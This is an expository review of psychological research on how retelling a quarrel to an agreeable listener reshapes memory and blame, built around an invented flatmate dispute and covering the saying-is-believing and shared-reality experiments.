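# How an agreeable listener changes a person's memory of a conflict

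## How people remember a quarrel, and what a listener can change

People who have quarrelled with someone often tell a listener about it, who may be a friend, a relative or an AI assistant, and the listener often agrees with them. Psychologists study whether such a conversation changes how the teller remembers the quarrel and judges who was to blame. The research runs from a 1978 experiment, in which people described a man to someone who liked or disliked him, to trials in 2026 of AI assistants that researchers had instructed to support the user's view.

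In an invented case, Becky and Lorna share a flat. On Sunday Lorna leaves a stack of dirty pans in the sink, and on Monday she texts Becky that she is working double shifts and will wash up on Tuesday night. Becky has put up with Lorna's pans for months without complaining. On Tuesday at six, Becky puts them in a bin bag and leaves it outside Lorna's bedroom door. When Lorna comes home at seven, Becky calls her a slob. Lorna answers that Becky is not her mother and still owes her forty pounds for electricity. Before she shuts her door, Lorna says she is sorry about the pans.

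Later that evening Becky phones her friend Gareth. She tells him about the pans, the months of pans before them, and the remarks about her not being Lorna's mother and about the electricity. She leaves out the text message and the apology, and instead of mentioning the bin bag, she says "I moved them". Gareth tells her that Lorna was out of order, that anyone would have snapped, and that the electricity was obviously a way of changing the subject.

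A month later, Becky's view of that Tuesday could differ in four ways because of the call. She may no longer recall the text message or the apology. She may remember the electricity remark as a dodge, though that night she thought it was a fair point made at a bad moment. She may put nine tenths of the blame on Lorna instead of two thirds. She may also feel surer of her view.

Each of these changes can happen without the others, so they need separate names. Evidence memory is memory for the specific things the two people said and did, such as the text, the bag and the apology. Gist is the short summary that remains when the details have gone, such as "she left her mess everywhere and then had a go at me". A blame judgement is a rating of who was responsible. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Becky would have one if she came to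 remember Lorna shouting first.

A person's judgement of blame can shift without any forgetting. In the vignette study *I and My Friends are Good People*, participants read a short description of an uncivil act and imagined themselves as either the person who did it or the person it was done to. Those who imagined having done it rated the behaviour more favourably (a mean of 4.52 against 3.74) and thought its cause more temporary (8.71 against 7.03). They also tended to blame the situation more, though that difference was not statistically significant. Participants had no time to forget what they had read, so if Becky blames Lorna more after the phone call, that alone doesn't show that she remembers the evening differently.

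### Remembering as rebuilding

Memory is open to change because people rebuild an event each time they recall it. *Was that how it happened?* (Rechdan, Sauerland, Hope and colleagues, 2016), an In-Mind article for general readers, reviews the classic demonstration, which Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. Bartlett had people read a Native North American folk tale, "War of the Ghosts", and write it down again after a delay. They dropped and altered details in line with their cultural schemas, meaning their organised general knowledge of how things usually go. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, the readers kept the general meaning but lost the specifics, and usually added embellishments that suited their view of the world.

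The scenario construction model, a more recent account, also holds that people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it. According to *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (2025), a person first retrieves the gist of the episode and then fills it out with details from the situation and their own knowledge. Anything that changes Becky's gist therefore also changes the starting point for her next recollection. If the gist has become "Lorna picks fights", a raised voice fits it more easily than an apology does.

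Evidence that people reconstruct their memories doesn't show that their memories of quarrels are mostly invention. *Why might animals remember?*, a paper on the functions of episodic memory (memory for particular past events), points out that "reconstruction and unreliability are not the same thing" and that laboratory procedures that reliably produce errors don't show how common errors are in ordinary life. In one famous real case, John Dean, formerly counsel to President Nixon, testified in detail to the Watergate committee about conversations that, it later turned out, Nixon had taped. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes. According to Rechdan and colleagues, Dean had the gist right but remembered specific episodes poorly and made himself more central than he had been.

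### The memory is lopsided before anyone hears it

Becky's version was already one-sided before she picked up the phone. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people for two true stories, one about a time when someone angered them and one about a time when they angered someone else. As victims, people tended to describe the provocation as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and as part of a long history with lasting harm. As perpetrators, they tended to describe the same kind of act as an isolated incident that had understandable reasons and was over. Perpetrators were also more likely to mention apologies, according to a mediator's summary of the paper, *Victims and Offenders* (2013). If Becky and Lorna fit this pattern, Lorna would be more likely than Becky to mention that she said "sorry about the pans".

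Each participant supplied both stories, so the contrast can't be explained by victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people. "The biases are in the roles," Baumeister and his colleagues wrote, in a passage that the mediator's essay quotes. They also proposed that such quarrels start when the victim puts up with a series of provocations and finally responds to all of them, while the perpetrator sees only the latest one and thinks the victim is overreacting. This closely matches Becky's Tuesday, when she was angry about months of pans but Lorna saw only the bin bag she came home to.

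There are two reasons for caution about the 1990 study. The two stories concerned different incidents and the researchers had no record of either, so some of the contrast may reflect which incidents people pick when asked for a grievance or a confession. Pemberton, Aarten and Mulder also argue in *Stories as property* (2018) that the setting and instructions made the perpetrators particularly likely to explain and justify what they had done. Offenders also tell other kinds of story, including boasts.

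Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided comparing accounts of different incidents by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. A control group was given neither role. The experimenters could then check each retelling against the original. In all three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both did so significantly more than the controls. They mostly left out facts that didn't suit their side. Perpetrators omitted facts about how severe the offence was and how responsible they were, and embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts. Victims emphasized the severity and played down anything good the perpetrator had done.

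People may leave a detail out of a retelling by choice rather than because they forgot it. The role groups still differed from the controls in a study where participants told the story a second time three to five days later, and in another where some participants were instructed to be as accurate as they could. However, the experimenters scored retellings rather than memory itself, and reading a story about strangers is less emotional than having a quarrel at home.

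The pattern starts early. In *Being hurt and hurting others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children and adolescents, from preschool to tenth grade, for one story about being the victim and one about being the perpetrator. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed, but they differed in what the children included and how they judged it morally.

Memories of a quarrel also keep changing afterwards. In *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events*, couples held two videotaped discussions of conflicts between them, and each partner reported on their own conduct at the time and again a week later. Among people who had found the discussions distressing, those uneasy with closeness later remembered being less supportive than they had first said, and those comfortable with it remembered being more supportive. The partners may have talked to others during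 that week, but the changes varied with their own attachment styles, which suggests that a good part of the change came from the partners themselves.

If Becky's account is one-sided a month later, that is not evidence that Gareth influenced it, because it would have been one-sided anyway. To show that the phone call had an effect, a researcher has to compare her with people who had the same kind of quarrel but not the same kind of conversation.

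### How far people alter what they tell

People then often alter events when they retell them, by their own admission. In *Spinning the stories of our lives* (Marsh and Tversky, 2004), participants recorded what they told others about events in their own lives, and when and how they told it. They labelled 61% of these retellings as distorted, meaning that they had exaggerated, omitted, played down or added something, but called only 42% inaccurate. Apparently, people can leave things out of a story and still think it is true.

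Tversky (2004), in *Narratives of Space, Time, and Life*, reports that the participants were undergraduates who kept the record for several weeks. The most common alteration was omitting important details (36% of stories), followed by exaggerating (26%) and playing down (25%). Only 13% of stories contained something that had not been part of the event. People tended to exaggerate and add details when they told a story to entertain, and to omit details and play them down when they told it to inform or regarded it as intense. A call to a friend after a row probably belongs with the intense stories, and Becky's alterations fit that pattern, since she left out two facts and played down a third.

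These figures cover everything the students talked about, including arguments, so they are not a rate for quarrels alone. They are also self-reports, and Tversky thinks tellers probably underestimate how much they change their stories. She gives the example of people telling their side of a dispute. If they add or omit plausible details, the listener may have no way to notice or to work out what really happened.

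### Three ways a conversation can change the memory

The phone call could have changed Becky's memory by any of three routes, which in real life nearly always occur together.

One is selective rehearsal, which only requires Gareth to be there to talk to. By telling one side, Becky practises recalling that side. The parts she tells grow stronger, and related parts that she leaves out grow harder to recall, an effect that psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (2026) describes it in speakers and in listeners who know the same material. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (2026) reviews experiments that found the effect in listeners' memories of the September 11 attacks, as well as in memory for lists of words. Tversky adds that the theme a teller imposes on a story, such as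 "my impossible flatmate", later serves as a cue for recalling whatever fits it, sometimes including things that never happened.

Speakers adjust what they say about a topic to fit what they know the listener thinks of it, which is known as audience tuning. This affects which details of a quarrel they rehearse. If Gareth has never liked Lorna, Becky is likely to choose harsher details to tell him from the first sentence.

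A listener can also change the memory by agreeing. When Gareth says that Lorna was out of order, he adds no fact about Tuesday, but he makes Becky's version seem better supported than it did when only she held it. In the research, shared reality is the experience of holding the same belief, feeling or judgement about something as another person, and social verification is treating another person's agreement as a sign that one's own view is true. But Gareth's agreement isn't independent. He knows about Tuesday only what Becky told him, so he is judging the events she selected, and he might have judged differently had he heard about the text message. To Becky, his agreement can easily sound like a second opinion on the evening itself. Such agreement probably affects mainly blame and confidence, and less directly which events she can recall.

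Agreement is also different from attention. Rechdan and colleagues, citing work by Monisha Pasupathi and others, report that attentive listeners draw more detailed accounts out of speakers and help them remember the event in the long run. A friend who listens closely without taking sides might therefore help Becky remember the quarrel better. Some listeners may not agree with her at all. Pemberton and colleagues describe how people who want to believe that the world is just may blame a victim instead. However, *Victims and Offenders*, written by a mediator, reports that parents, spouses and friends tend to adopt the perspective of whichever party they support.

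Finally, a listener can change a memory by supplying new material. Psychologists call the spread of a memory from one person to another social contagion, and *Memory's Malleability* traces the research back to Elizabeth Loftus. In her experiments, people watched slides of a traffic accident and then received information that partly contradicted them. Some later recalled the false information as something they had seen. Ordinary conversation can have the same effect. In a study by Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger, which Rechdan and colleagues describe, a participant and a confederate of the experimenters looked at pictures of household scenes and then took turns recalling the contents. The confederate named some objects that had not been there, and participants later sometimes listed those objects themselves, having forgotten where the detail came from.

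Gareth was not in the flat, so he has few details to plant in Becky's memory. But he can freely offer interpretations, and he did when he said that the electricity remark was a way of changing the subject. No recording of the evening could settle whether he was right. If Becky adopts his interpretation and later forgets that it was his, she may still remember the remark word for word but understand it differently than she did before.

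Experiments generally isolate one route by which memory changes, and their results don't automatically apply to the others. Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, had people write a slanted letter about a character in a story and then tested their memory of the story. No listener was there to agree, so any change came from the writers' own selection. An experimenter has to hold the telling constant and vary the reply to isolate agreement, and control what the listener adds to isolate supplied material. Becky would be compared with a Becky who wrote her version down for nobody, one whose friend heard her out without taking a side, and one whose friend said only "you're right" and didn't mention his theory about the electricity.

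## Describing a person to someone who likes or dislikes him

In the standard experiment on audience tuning, reported in *Saying Is Believing* (Higgins and Rholes, 1978), people described a man they had never met to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The experiment shares with Becky's phone call a listener whose opinion is known and a speaker who chooses the words, but it leaves out nearly everything else, including the quarrel.

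The experimenter first explains that the participant will read a short essay about a man and then describe him, without naming him, to another volunteer. Higgins and Rholes called the man Donald, and later researchers often call him Michael. The volunteer knows Michael and has to pick him out of a group from the description. The experimenter mentions in passing that the volunteer likes or dislikes Michael. In most of these experiments, the volunteer is fictional.

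Every passage of the essay describes behaviour that could reflect a good trait or a bad one. *Shared Reality* (Higgins et al., 2021) quotes a passage in which anything Michael decides to do "is as good as done", however long or hard the job, and he rarely changes his mind even when it might be better to. A reader could call him persistent or stubborn. In another passage, he has little contact with people outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone, which a reader could see as independent or aloof.

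The participant writes the description, does something unrelated for a while, and then tries to write out the original essay as accurately as possible. According to a review by Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), the wait has ranged from about ten minutes to several weeks.

People who thought the listener liked Michael described him more kindly than people who thought the listener disliked him. Tact alone could explain that difference, but their memories differed too. Although everyone had read equally ambiguous passages, those who had written kindly recalled a more likeable man than those who had written harshly. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. Higgins and Rholes found it even among people who weren't asked to recall the passages until two weeks later, so an earlier memory test can't have fixed the slanted version in their minds.

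### Scoring the slant

Two coders score each written recollection by comparing it with the essay passage by passage, without knowing what the writer had heard about the listener. They mark each passage for favourable or unfavourable distortion, then rate the whole recollection from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). For example, remembering the passage about Michael's determination as "he finishes what he starts, however hard it gets" would get a positive score because it keeps only the admirable half. "He won't back down even when he's wrong" would get a negative score, and a version with both halves would score about zero.

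Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, used this method with 65 students in Cologne. Messages averaged +1.00 for a listener who liked Michael and −0.86 for one who disliked him. Before the memory test, about half the students heard that the listener had identified Michael correctly, and their recall averaged +0.84 and −0.63 respectively on a scale from −5 to +5. Both averages were less than one point from neutral, so the shift was large only relative to the ordinary variation between people. The standardised difference, d, was 1.23, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

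The score measures the tone of a recollection, not how much of the essay it includes. A student who forgot four of the six passages and reported the other two fairly would score zero. A shift in Becky's score would be good evidence that her memory of the gist had changed, but weaker evidence that she had lost particular facts such as the text message.

The Cologne team tested participants' recall of Michael instead of asking their opinion of him, because people can more easily correct an opinion when they suspect that something has swayed it. Todorov (2002), in *Communication effects on memory and judgment*, found this difference. When participants learned the listener's attitude in a subtle way, their judgement and memory of the man both leaned toward it. When the experimenter made the attitude blatant, they corrected their judgement, but their recall stayed slanted and they falsely recognised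 personality traits that fitted the listener's view. Becky could therefore form a fair opinion of Lorna and still have a slanted memory of Tuesday. The vignette study of uncivil acts found a different pattern, in which judgement shifted without any forgetting.

### People who never wrote the message

Knowing the listener's opinion may be enough to slant a person's memory, even if the person says nothing. Studies from the 1950s seemed to support this, because people who only expected to address a certain audience remembered an ambiguous text differently. Manis et al. (1974) offered the plausible explanation that someone preparing to speak for a sponsor might concentrate on arguments that support the sponsor and care less about remembering the others.

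Higgins and Rholes tested this with participants who learned the listener's attitude, read the essay and expected to write a message, but never wrote one. Their recall was not slanted toward the listener's attitude. This fits several later experiments reviewed by Echterhoff and colleagues, in which the listener's attitude had much less effect on recall, and often no detectable effect, once the researchers statistically controlled for how favourable each person's message was.

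This is the most important control in the experiment because it links the change in memory to the act of describing the person to the listener. Becky may have known for years that Gareth can't stand Lorna. But if his phone had been off that Tuesday and she hadn't been able to talk to him, the 1978 result would give no reason to expect her memory to shift toward his opinion of Lorna.

In a 2007 repeat by Higgins and others, a single listener again made no difference unless participants wrote to him. But when they expected to address three people who all held the same view of Michael, their recall leaned toward that view even if they wrote nothing. If all of someone's friends dislike a flatmate, just expecting to tell them about the flatmate might be enough to make that person's memories of the flatmate more negative.

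The control also leaves open why describing Michael to a listener affects recall. Participants who wrote nothing had neither practice at describing him nor contact with the listener, and either difference could explain their unslanted recall.

### Remembering one's own words

Higgins and Rholes first gave a purely cognitive explanation. A person describing Michael has to choose words for what he does, and those words later guide how the person reconstructs the memory. Someone who wrote "stubborn" starts from that word and fills in behaviour to match. Psychologists already knew that labels can affect impressions. In an older study that Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) discuss, students rated a new instructor more favourably if the experimenter had called the instructor warm rather than cold beforehand.

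A simpler version is that people mistake their own wording for the original. When participants try to recall the essay, they would recall their message instead, because it is more recent, people remember what they produce better than what they read, and writing a recollection is more like writing a message than like reading an essay. Rehearsing mainly the kind details or mainly the harsh ones could add to this.

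In an experiment from 2008, whose figures Higgins et al. reproduce, more slanted messages did not produce more slanted memories, so wording alone cannot explain why a writer's memory becomes slanted. Under ordinary instructions, the messages for the two kinds of listener differed by 2.1 points. The difference rose to 4.2 points when the experimenters paid participants to suit the listener, and to 8.4 when they told them to exaggerate for entertainment, but only the group given ordinary instructions showed slanted recall.

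*Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) reports that the 2008 experiments also checked how well participants could tell their message from the essay, and how much of the essay they had rehearsed or could accurately retrieve. None of these explained the slant in recall.

A defender of the cognitive explanation could reply that people who exaggerate for money or fun know they are exaggerating, so they discount their own words when they try to remember. That may be right, but it adds a condition to the original theory, because memory then depends on whether speakers take their own description seriously. Higgins later proposed that speakers take it seriously when they feel that they and the listener share the view. The evidence on discounting is mixed. When an experimenter openly told people to match the listener's attitude, Todorov still found slanted recall,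 but the 2008 team found none.

The cognitive explanation still seems partly right. FOR 2812's *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a project description from a German research unit, reports that people who had tuned a message to a listener's attitude responded faster to traits that fitted that attitude than to traits that didn't. The chosen words seem to come to mind more easily afterwards, but that isn't enough to explain when memory shifts.

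### How well the effect has held up

Researchers have found the effect many times since 1978, in several countries. According to the 2009 review, it also appears when speakers adjust their descriptions to what a listener knows rather than what he likes, when they describe a small group, and when they have watched a film of the behaviour instead of reading about it. In one study closer to a quarrel, students witnessed an incident and retold it to suit a listener's opinion of the suspects. Their own memories and judgements then moved toward that opinion, and moved further if the listener came from a similar academic background.

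The published effects are large. Based on earlier work, including Todorov's, the Cologne team expected a d of about 1.2, and they found 1.23. A pilot study of 37 people by Kopietz and colleagues found 1.24. But small studies tend to produce large published figures. With two groups of sixteen, roughly the size of the groups behind the Cologne figure, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, smaller effects will be missing from the record. The average effect could well be smaller than 1.2, and there appears to be no meta-analysis of the saying-is-believing effect or preregistered direct replication of the 1978 experiment to test this.

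Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, compared typing with talking, which matters here because people mostly type to AI assistants. They recruited 80 students in Tianjin and dropped ten who were highly suspicious of the set-up. Each of the remaining 70 described one person by typing and another face to face. The listener was the experimenters' confederate, who was present in the laboratory and supposedly liked the people described (for 34 students) or disliked them (for 36). The students tried to recall each original text after a three-minute break. The average scores, on the usual scale from −5 to +5, were as follows.

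| | Typing | Face to face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message, listener likes the person | +1.24 | +2.15 |
| Message, listener dislikes the person | −1.40 | −0.60 |
| Recall, listener likes the person | +1.70 | +3.17 |
| Recall, listener dislikes the person | −2.10 | −0.59 |

Yin and Liu conclude that typing strengthens the effect when the listener dislikes the person and weakens it when the listener likes him. They suggest that people who can't be seen feel freer to be negative. But they based this conclusion on how far each score lay from zero. The usual measure of the effect is the gap between the two kinds of listener, which was almost the same for typing (3.80 points) as for talking face to face (3.76). The overall tone of recall was about 1.5 points lower after typing, whether the listener liked or disliked the person. Typing may not have caused this difference, because, as the paper describes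 the materials, one person's description was used for typing and another's for talking. The students may have found the person described in the typing setting less likeable.

The face-to-face listener could also show agreement or disagreement through expressions and gestures, which wasn't possible with typed messages. That didn't widen the gap in recall either.

The study adds support for the direction of the effect, but its numbers are a poor guide to the size. The gaps in recall are more than three and a half times the typical spread of scores within a group, about three times the effect in Cologne. Recall was also more slanted than the messages, whose gaps were only 2.64 and 2.75 points. In Cologne, recall was slightly less slanted than the messages. If memory follows the message, it is hard to explain why recall would be so much more slanted here.

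### From a stranger to a flatmate

Michael is a stranger, and participants usually have no opinion of him when they learn the listener's. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that such people are forming a view rather than checking one they already hold. Becky already has a view, formed over months of trouble with pans. Kopietz and colleagues came closer to her situation by revealing the listener's attitude only after participants had read the essay. The effect appeared in the pilot study and in a larger experiment with 156 students. But an impression formed minutes earlier from a page of text is much easier to change than a grievance like Becky's.

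Researchers have only recently begun to study the speaker's own prior opinion, for example in Wagner and Echterhoff (2025), *Audience tuning effects on communicators’ memory*. The project, which ran at the University of Münster from November 2022 to October 2025, started from the prediction that listeners would have less influence on people who are confident in their own judgement. If so, Gareth's dislike of Lorna would barely change Becky's memory of the dirty pans, which she is sure about. It could change her memory of the electricity remark more, because that remark, like Michael's stubbornness, can fairly be read in two ways.

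Participants also have nothing at stake. Michael has not wronged them, and nothing in the essay reflects on their own conduct. Becky has put someone's pans in a bin bag and called her a slob, so she has reasons to remember the evening in her own favour whoever is listening. FOR 2812 expected people to be especially resistant to a listener's view of their behaviour if they needed to protect themselves and were sure of their own judgement. People unsure of what they had done should accept a listener's view more easily, even an unflattering one.

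Finally, participants know the listener's opinion before they start to write. That fits Becky's call if Gareth has never liked Lorna. It fits less well if Becky calls someone who has never heard of Lorna and adopts Becky's opinion as she talks, because then the listener is adapting to the speaker. In the standard procedure, no one tells the participant that the description of Michael was fair, so the experiment can show how knowing Gareth's opinion affects Becky's story and memory, but not what happens when he tells her she is right.

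## What changes when the listener confirms the message

In 2005, Echterhoff and colleagues in Cologne added a step to the standard experiment. Ten minutes after participants had described Michael, the experimenter told some of them that the listener had identified him from the description, and told the others that the listener had not. Participants could no longer change their descriptions, but the feedback still changed what they later recalled about Michael.

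The experiment tested a theory that Hardin and Higgins set out in a 1996 chapter subtitled "How social verification makes the subjective objective". According to the theory, another person's agreement can make a private impression feel like a fact.

### What counts as a shared reality

Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) set four conditions for a shared reality. First, two people must have an inner state in common, such as a belief or a feeling, and not just the same behaviour. If a boy copies every nod of his sister's head while she listens to her favourite song, she feels mocked rather than understood. Second, the state must be about something, so catching a friend's bad mood isn't enough. Third, the shared state must come from suitable motives, which rules out agreeing with someone for money. Fourth, the person must experience the match, so two friends who hold the same opinion without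 either knowing what the other thinks don't have a shared reality.

That experience can be mistaken. In one of their examples, a newcomer to a laboratory finds its members arrogant and assumes that another newcomer, who looks tense at a meeting, feels the same. The other newcomer actually idolises them and is nervous. The first newcomer has a shared reality with her until she explains this. Similarly, Gareth might privately think that Becky behaved badly with the bin bag. If he told her that anyone would have snapped, and she believed he meant it, she would still have a shared reality with him.

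People seek shared realities mainly to understand the world (the epistemic motive) and to feel close to others (the relational motive). The epistemic motive grows stronger when the facts are unclear. In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which appears to move because of small eye movements. When they judged in groups how far it moved, their estimates converged, and different groups settled on different answers. They kept to their group's answer when they later judged alone.

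Hardin and Higgins compared agreement to scientists' checks on a measurement. A view seems reliable when someone else shares it, because it has come up twice and will probably come up again. It also seems valid, in that it appears to describe the thing itself rather than the observer's mood. When a listener agrees with Becky, she goes from thinking "I found her rude" to thinking "she was rude".

The theory therefore predicts that a slanted description will affect the speaker's memory only if the speaker believes the listener shares the view and is someone worth sharing it with. If memory shifted only because of the words speakers chose or the details they rehearsed, what they learned after writing should make no difference.

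### When the listener fails to recognise the man

Echterhoff and colleagues ran three experiments, with about 16 students in each group. The table gives the average tone of recall on the usual scale from −5 to +5. The last column gives the difference in recall tone between the two kinds of listener.

| Students | Listener | News of the listener's guess | Recall, listener likes Michael | Recall, listener dislikes him | Gap |
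| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | Fellow student | Success | +0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 65 | Fellow student | Failure | +0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 66 | Fellow student | None | +0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 66 | Trainee hairdresser | None | +0.75 | +0.29 | 0.46 |
| 127 | Fellow student | Success | +1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 127 | Fellow student | Failure | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 127 | Trainee hairdresser | Success | +0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
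| 127 | Trainee hairdresser | Failure | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

After news of a failure, a fellow student's attitude had almost no effect on recall. The difference between success and failure was statistically significant in the experiment with 65 students, and more clearly so in the one with 127. In the larger experiment, the standardised effect of the fellow student's attitude on recall was 1.40 after a success and 0.08 after a failure.

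Both groups wrote equally slanted messages, so writing them can't explain why only one group's recall was slanted. The slanted message also doesn't seem to have erased the essay from memory, since one sentence from the experimenter was enough to make people's recall neutral on average. If Becky's memory works the same way, she might still be able to recall the text message and the apology after telling the story without them.

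In the experiment with 66 students, nobody heard how the listener had done. Yet when the listener was a fellow student, the gap was 1.73 points, about as large as when people were told that the listener had succeeded. When the experimenter asked, 64 of the 66 assumed that the listener had identified Michael. People who heard of a success therefore learned nothing new, and only hearing of a failure changed the result. Comparing small groups across experiments is imprecise, but these figures give no evidence that confirmation from a trusted listener slants memory more than silence does.

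By this reasoning, Gareth's "you're right" on the phone might have added little if Becky already assumed he was on her side. Saying "That doesn't sound like Lorna" might have had more effect.

Confirmation seems to matter more when the speaker is unsure the message will succeed. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe a 2008 study by Hausmann, Levine and Higgins in which participants wrote to three people at once and were unsure whether the message would work. The participants' recall leaned toward the group's attitude only if they heard that the group had correctly identified the person described in the message.

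### Whose confirmation counts

Leon Festinger argued in 1950 that people need agreement only from the group they compare themselves with. To test this, the Cologne team told some students that the listener was a trainee at a nearby hairdressing school. The team chose this group because students in a pretest felt little similarity to hairdressing trainees and didn't much like them, but still slanted their descriptions to suit them.

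When the students weren't told what the listener had guessed, they slanted their messages for the trainee too, but their recall was barely slanted. The gap in recall was 0.46 points for a trainee, compared with 1.73 for a fellow student. Before the recall test, the students had rated from 1 to 7 whether the listener was someone "whose judgment about other people one can trust". They gave fellow students an average of about 4.5 and trainees about 3.9, and students who gave higher ratings also had more slanted recall.

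The listener's group mattered less in the experiment with 127 students. After a success, the trainee's attitude had an effect of 0.62, which narrowly missed significance, and the difference between the two kinds of listener was no longer reliable. The students also trusted the listener about a point more after a success than after a failure, whichever group the listener belonged to, so an outsider can apparently earn trust by understanding the message.

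Psychologists use the term epistemic authority for how far someone trusts a listener as a source of knowledge on a subject. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, raised the listener's epistemic authority in two ways. German participants wrote a description of a man, and in the standard set-up their memory was less slanted when they wrote to a Turkish listener than when they wrote to a German one. With Turkish listeners, the slant appeared when the man was also Turkish, which made the listener seem better placed to judge him, and when participants wrote to three listeners who all held the same opinion.

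Expertise alone doesn't give a listener this authority. In a 2009 experiment that Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine summarise, students described an employee either to a student temp or to a member of the company's board. The board member was better qualified to judge staff. Students slanted their descriptions for both listeners, but only those who wrote to the temp had slanted memories. Students also trusted the temp more, on a measure that included how close they wanted to be to the listener. A friend who knows little about shared flats could therefore affect Becky's memory more than a housing adviser would.

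The personal connection can also change after the message is sent. In *Adjusting shared reality* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2013), participants wrote to a listener from another group. Their memory shifted toward his view if he told them himself that he had succeeded, but not if the experimenter told them. In two further experiments, this shift disappeared when participants learned that their message had gone to the wrong person, even when that person belonged to their own group.

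The study with personal feedback is probably the closest of these to Gareth's reply, because the listener himself responds to the speaker. But he tells her that he worked out who she was describing, not that her description was fair. A listener could easily recognise a mutual acquaintance from an unfair description.

### Tuning for the wrong reasons

The theory also predicts that speakers won't believe a slanted message if they slanted it for a reason other than wanting to understand or connect. The 2008 experiments on payment and entertainment fit this prediction, since the bigger slants didn't affect speakers' memory. People who had exaggerated to amuse the listener didn't regard their message as a valid description of Michael, and they trusted the listener's view less than people under ordinary instructions did.

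Another experiment from the 2008 set had a similar result. German students wrote about Michael to either a German or a Turkish listener, and slanted their messages equally for both. Those who wrote to the Turkish listener reported more often that they had made an effort to suit the listener, and their memory of Michael didn't follow their messages. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine think these students were trying to appear polite and unprejudiced, and so didn't take the message as their own view.

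Kopietz and colleagues more directly manipulated the wish to know. They had students judge people in ambiguous pictures, then told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. Students who believed they were poor judges slanted their descriptions more, and their recall followed what they had written. They also ended up more confident in their view of Michael. Among students who believed they were good judges, the tone of the message did not predict the tone of recall.

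The effect of wanting to be close to the listener is harder to isolate. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, participants wrote to a listener they had earlier rated as desirable or undesirable to talk to. Only those with a desirable listener had slanted memories, but they were also the only ones who had slanted their messages. The wish to be close may therefore have affected memory only by changing what people wrote. The studies with outsiders better separate the effect on memory from the effect on messages, because participants in every group slanted their messages.

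### Two listeners who disagree

People often tell the same story to several friends. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022), 151 Columbia students read an essay about a man called James and described him to two listeners, one who liked him and one who disliked him. The essay contained four favourable, four unfavourable and four ambiguous passages. The students slanted each message toward its reader, regardless of which message they wrote first. About ten minutes later, they heard that one listener had identified James and the other had not.

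Students who heard that James's admirer had succeeded then recalled James more favourably (+0.66 on average) than students who heard that his critic had succeeded (−0.01). The standardised effect was about 0.43, roughly a third of what the Cologne team found with a single listener. The groups didn't differ in how many passages they recalled.

The design separates the effect of telling from the effect of the listener's response unusually well. Every student had written both a kind and a harsh description, so they had practised both sides about equally, and only the news about the listeners differed. The result suggests that if Becky told her story to Gareth and then to a friend who was fond of Lorna, her later memory would lean toward the version she told whichever listener seemed to have understood her.

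The design can't show whether success drew students toward one listener or failure pushed them away from the other, because each student heard both kinds of news at once. When 109 of the students tried to recall the essay again a week later, the news made no detectable difference. Pinelli and colleagues found that the tone of the message to the successful listener didn't account for the shift in recall. They suggest that students had no consistent description of their own after giving two opposite messages, so the students adopted the attitude of the listener they trusted. But the researchers didn't measure trust, and they accept that the successful listener may simply have come to mind more easily.

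### Mood, confidence and guessing the purpose

Mood probably doesn't explain why students' recall was less slanted after they heard that their message had failed, although such news is unpleasant and mood affects what people remember. In two of their experiments, Echterhoff and colleagues asked students about their mood just before the recall test, and mood didn't predict how slanted a student's recall was in either. They used only one question, so this isn't conclusive. But after a failure, one group's recall was less favourable and the other's was less unfavourable. A bad mood wouldn't easily produce both changes, because it should make everyone's recollections gloomier.

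A more serious alternative explanation is that students lost confidence in the description. A student who hears that nobody recognised Michael may conclude that the description was poor and stop relying on it, even without a shared reality. The Cologne team point out that students trusted the listener less after a failure, but a student who thought the description was good could have blamed the listener for it.

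The misdelivered messages are better evidence for the theory. Speakers who learned that their message went to the wrong person had no reason to think it was inaccurate, yet the slant disappeared. They seem to rely on their description partly because a particular person has received it. Small experiments can mislead, though, and most of this work comes from one network of researchers around Echterhoff and Higgins.

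The theory has also moved closer to the confidence account. In a 2017 review, *Creating shared reality in interpersonal and intergroup communication*, Echterhoff and Higgins treat the speaker's own judgement, the listener's judgement and the message as separate influences on the speaker's final view. Each has more influence the more confident the speaker is that it is valid. On this account, a listener's agreement affects the speaker's view largely by raising the speaker's confidence, so confidence is part of the theory's explanation rather than an alternative to it. Researchers still disagree about how much the wish for closeness adds.

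Participants might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, but the instructions asked them to recall the essay word for word if they could, so anyone trying to please the experimenters should have aimed for accuracy. Nearly all of the 127 students remembered the listener's attitude correctly, so forgetting that attitude doesn't explain why the slant disappeared after failure. Pinelli and colleagues still found an effect after dropping 36 people who seemed suspicious or didn't believe in the listeners.

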